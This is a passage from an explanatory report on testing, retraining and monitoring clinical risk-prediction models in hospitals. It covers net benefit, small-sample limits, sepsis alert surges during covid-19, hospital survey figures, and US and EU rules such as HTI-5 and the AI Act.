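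At a 5% risk threshold, the net benefit was 0.035 for the final retrained model and about 0.03 for the original, so the gain from retraining was equivalent to correctly identifying about five more patients per 1,000. The paper's interpretation of 0.035 as a reduction of 3.5 percentage points in readmissions and deaths is too strong, because net benefit counts patients whom the model identifies, and doctors can't prevent every event they foresee.

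Subgroups can have too few outcomes to measure a model's performance precisely. For gastroenterology patients, the final model's AUC was 0.63, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.92. Only 38 of these patients died or returned to intensive care over the full nine years.

### The case for repeated testing, and the objections

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argued in *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model* (2023) that no number of successful tests can settle whether a model works, because patients and measurements vary between places and over time. They still consider validation worthwhile, and want researchers to develop fewer new models and test the promising ones more often and more thoroughly. The Leiden study supports their argument, because even a certified model needed retraining when moved between two university hospitals in the same country.

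The work required is a serious objection to testing and adapting a model. Before they could test anything, the Leiden researchers had to match the variables of two different record systems one by one. They warn that the labour of building and maintaining highly tailored models could cancel out much of their benefit.

Small hospitals also have too few events to measure a model's discrimination precisely, whatever their budget. A unit with 1,000 admissions a year and Leiden's event rate would have 57 events. If it measured an AUC of 0.75, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.68 to 0.82, so a full year of data would not be enough to distinguish the original model's performance from the retrained one's. Such a hospital would do better to rely on a pooled test at similar hospitals for discrimination, and to check locally that the data reach the model correctly, that the number of alerts is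 manageable and that the average prediction is about right.

The most difficult objection is that a model's predictions can change the outcomes used to test it. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk without treatment for 1,000 patients, and the hospital treats everyone above 15%. If treatment halves the risk, 100 patients have the event instead of 200, so the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. A more effective treatment would make this apparent error larger. If the hospital then recalibrates the model to these outcomes, the patients' predicted risk falls to 10% and they no longer qualify for treatment, so their actual risk returns to 20%.

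A silent run avoids this because nobody acts on the scores. After launch, the hospital can record who received treatment because of an alert, or introduce the model on some wards first and compare them with the rest. Both methods are imperfect, and once every ward uses the model, the hospital no longer has a comparison group.

### Monitoring after launch

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the problem was widespread. Across the hospitals, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% in the third week before the first covid-19 case to 21% in the third week after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the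 number of patients fell by 35%.

The study did not measure accuracy, and the model may have been working as intended, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But even a correct alert can be useless if staff have no time to respond, or if the response is designed for bacterial sepsis and the patient has covid-19. Counting alerts is a good early warning because it needs no outcome data, but it can't show whether a model has become inaccurate.

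The pandemic had less effect on models elsewhere. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) evaluated models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, using about 370,000 hospital cases from 2009 to 2021. The researchers trained the models on earlier years, tested them on later ones, and found no significant change in AUC and no surge in alerts. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but with no detectable loss of net benefit.

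That is encouraging, though the corresponding author works for a company that sells hospital software. The sepsis and delirium outcomes also came from billing codes assigned at discharge, which don't record when the condition began. The result also means that a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the shift. In a reasonable programme, the hospital tracks the number of alerts and missing inputs weekly, checks calibration and sensitivity as often as the number of events allows, and names someone with the authority to switch the model off.

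### How many US hospitals test their models?

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive models within their record systems in 2024. The table covers those hospitals.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
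| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored or evaluated at least some models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored or evaluated all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

Healthcare Dive reports lower figures from a study in *Health Affairs*, which found that 61% of hospitals tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested for bias. These are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most" models, so the two sources probably differ mainly in what they count.

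The true rate of adequate testing is probably lower than any of these figures. Hospitals reported their own practice, only about half of those invited responded in 2024, and a hospital that had calculated only a single AUC would count as having tested for accuracy. The survey had no questions about calibration or the number of events in each subgroup.

Hospitals with fewer resources are less likely to use predictive models, and those that do are less likely to test them. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals in a larger system. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients in 2025. Independent hospitals still lagged, as did those in the most deprived areas.

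### Reporting standards and legal requirements

A buyer can use two research standards to assess a published study of a model. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop or test a prediction model. It covers the source and dates of the data, the definition of the outcome, the handling of missing data, and performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy, given its participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and whether those results apply to their own patients. Neither standard is legally binding, and a model described in a well-reported study can still fail locally.

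A US federal requirement to disclose such information is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, including its training data, intended population, validation and monitoring. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares this "model card" to a nutrition label. A new rule, HTI-5, removes the model card requirement and software developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. The rule was published on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's official review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

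Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes the government's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance was expensive, and other rules already cover safety and discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. These staff can still get the information, but only by requiring it in the purchase contract, and a small hospital has less power to insist on that.

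The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some prediction software as a medical device, but it does not review many of the tools built into record systems. A federal nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule does not require them to test a model's accuracy on their own patients.

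In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a CE mark as a medical device, which involves a clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale. De Hond and colleagues noted that neither a CE mark nor FDA approval required evidence that a model works at other hospitals.

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices that need outside certification and AI that sets prices or assesses risk in health insurance. Developers must use data that suit the place and setting where the system will operate, and organizations that use the system must monitor it. A hospital that substantially modifies such a system, which could include retraining it on local data, can take on the developer's legal duties.

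The Act originally applied these obligations from August 2026 for insurance and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and EU lawmakers took up the proposal in 2026. Hospitals and insurers therefore need to check which date applies to them.
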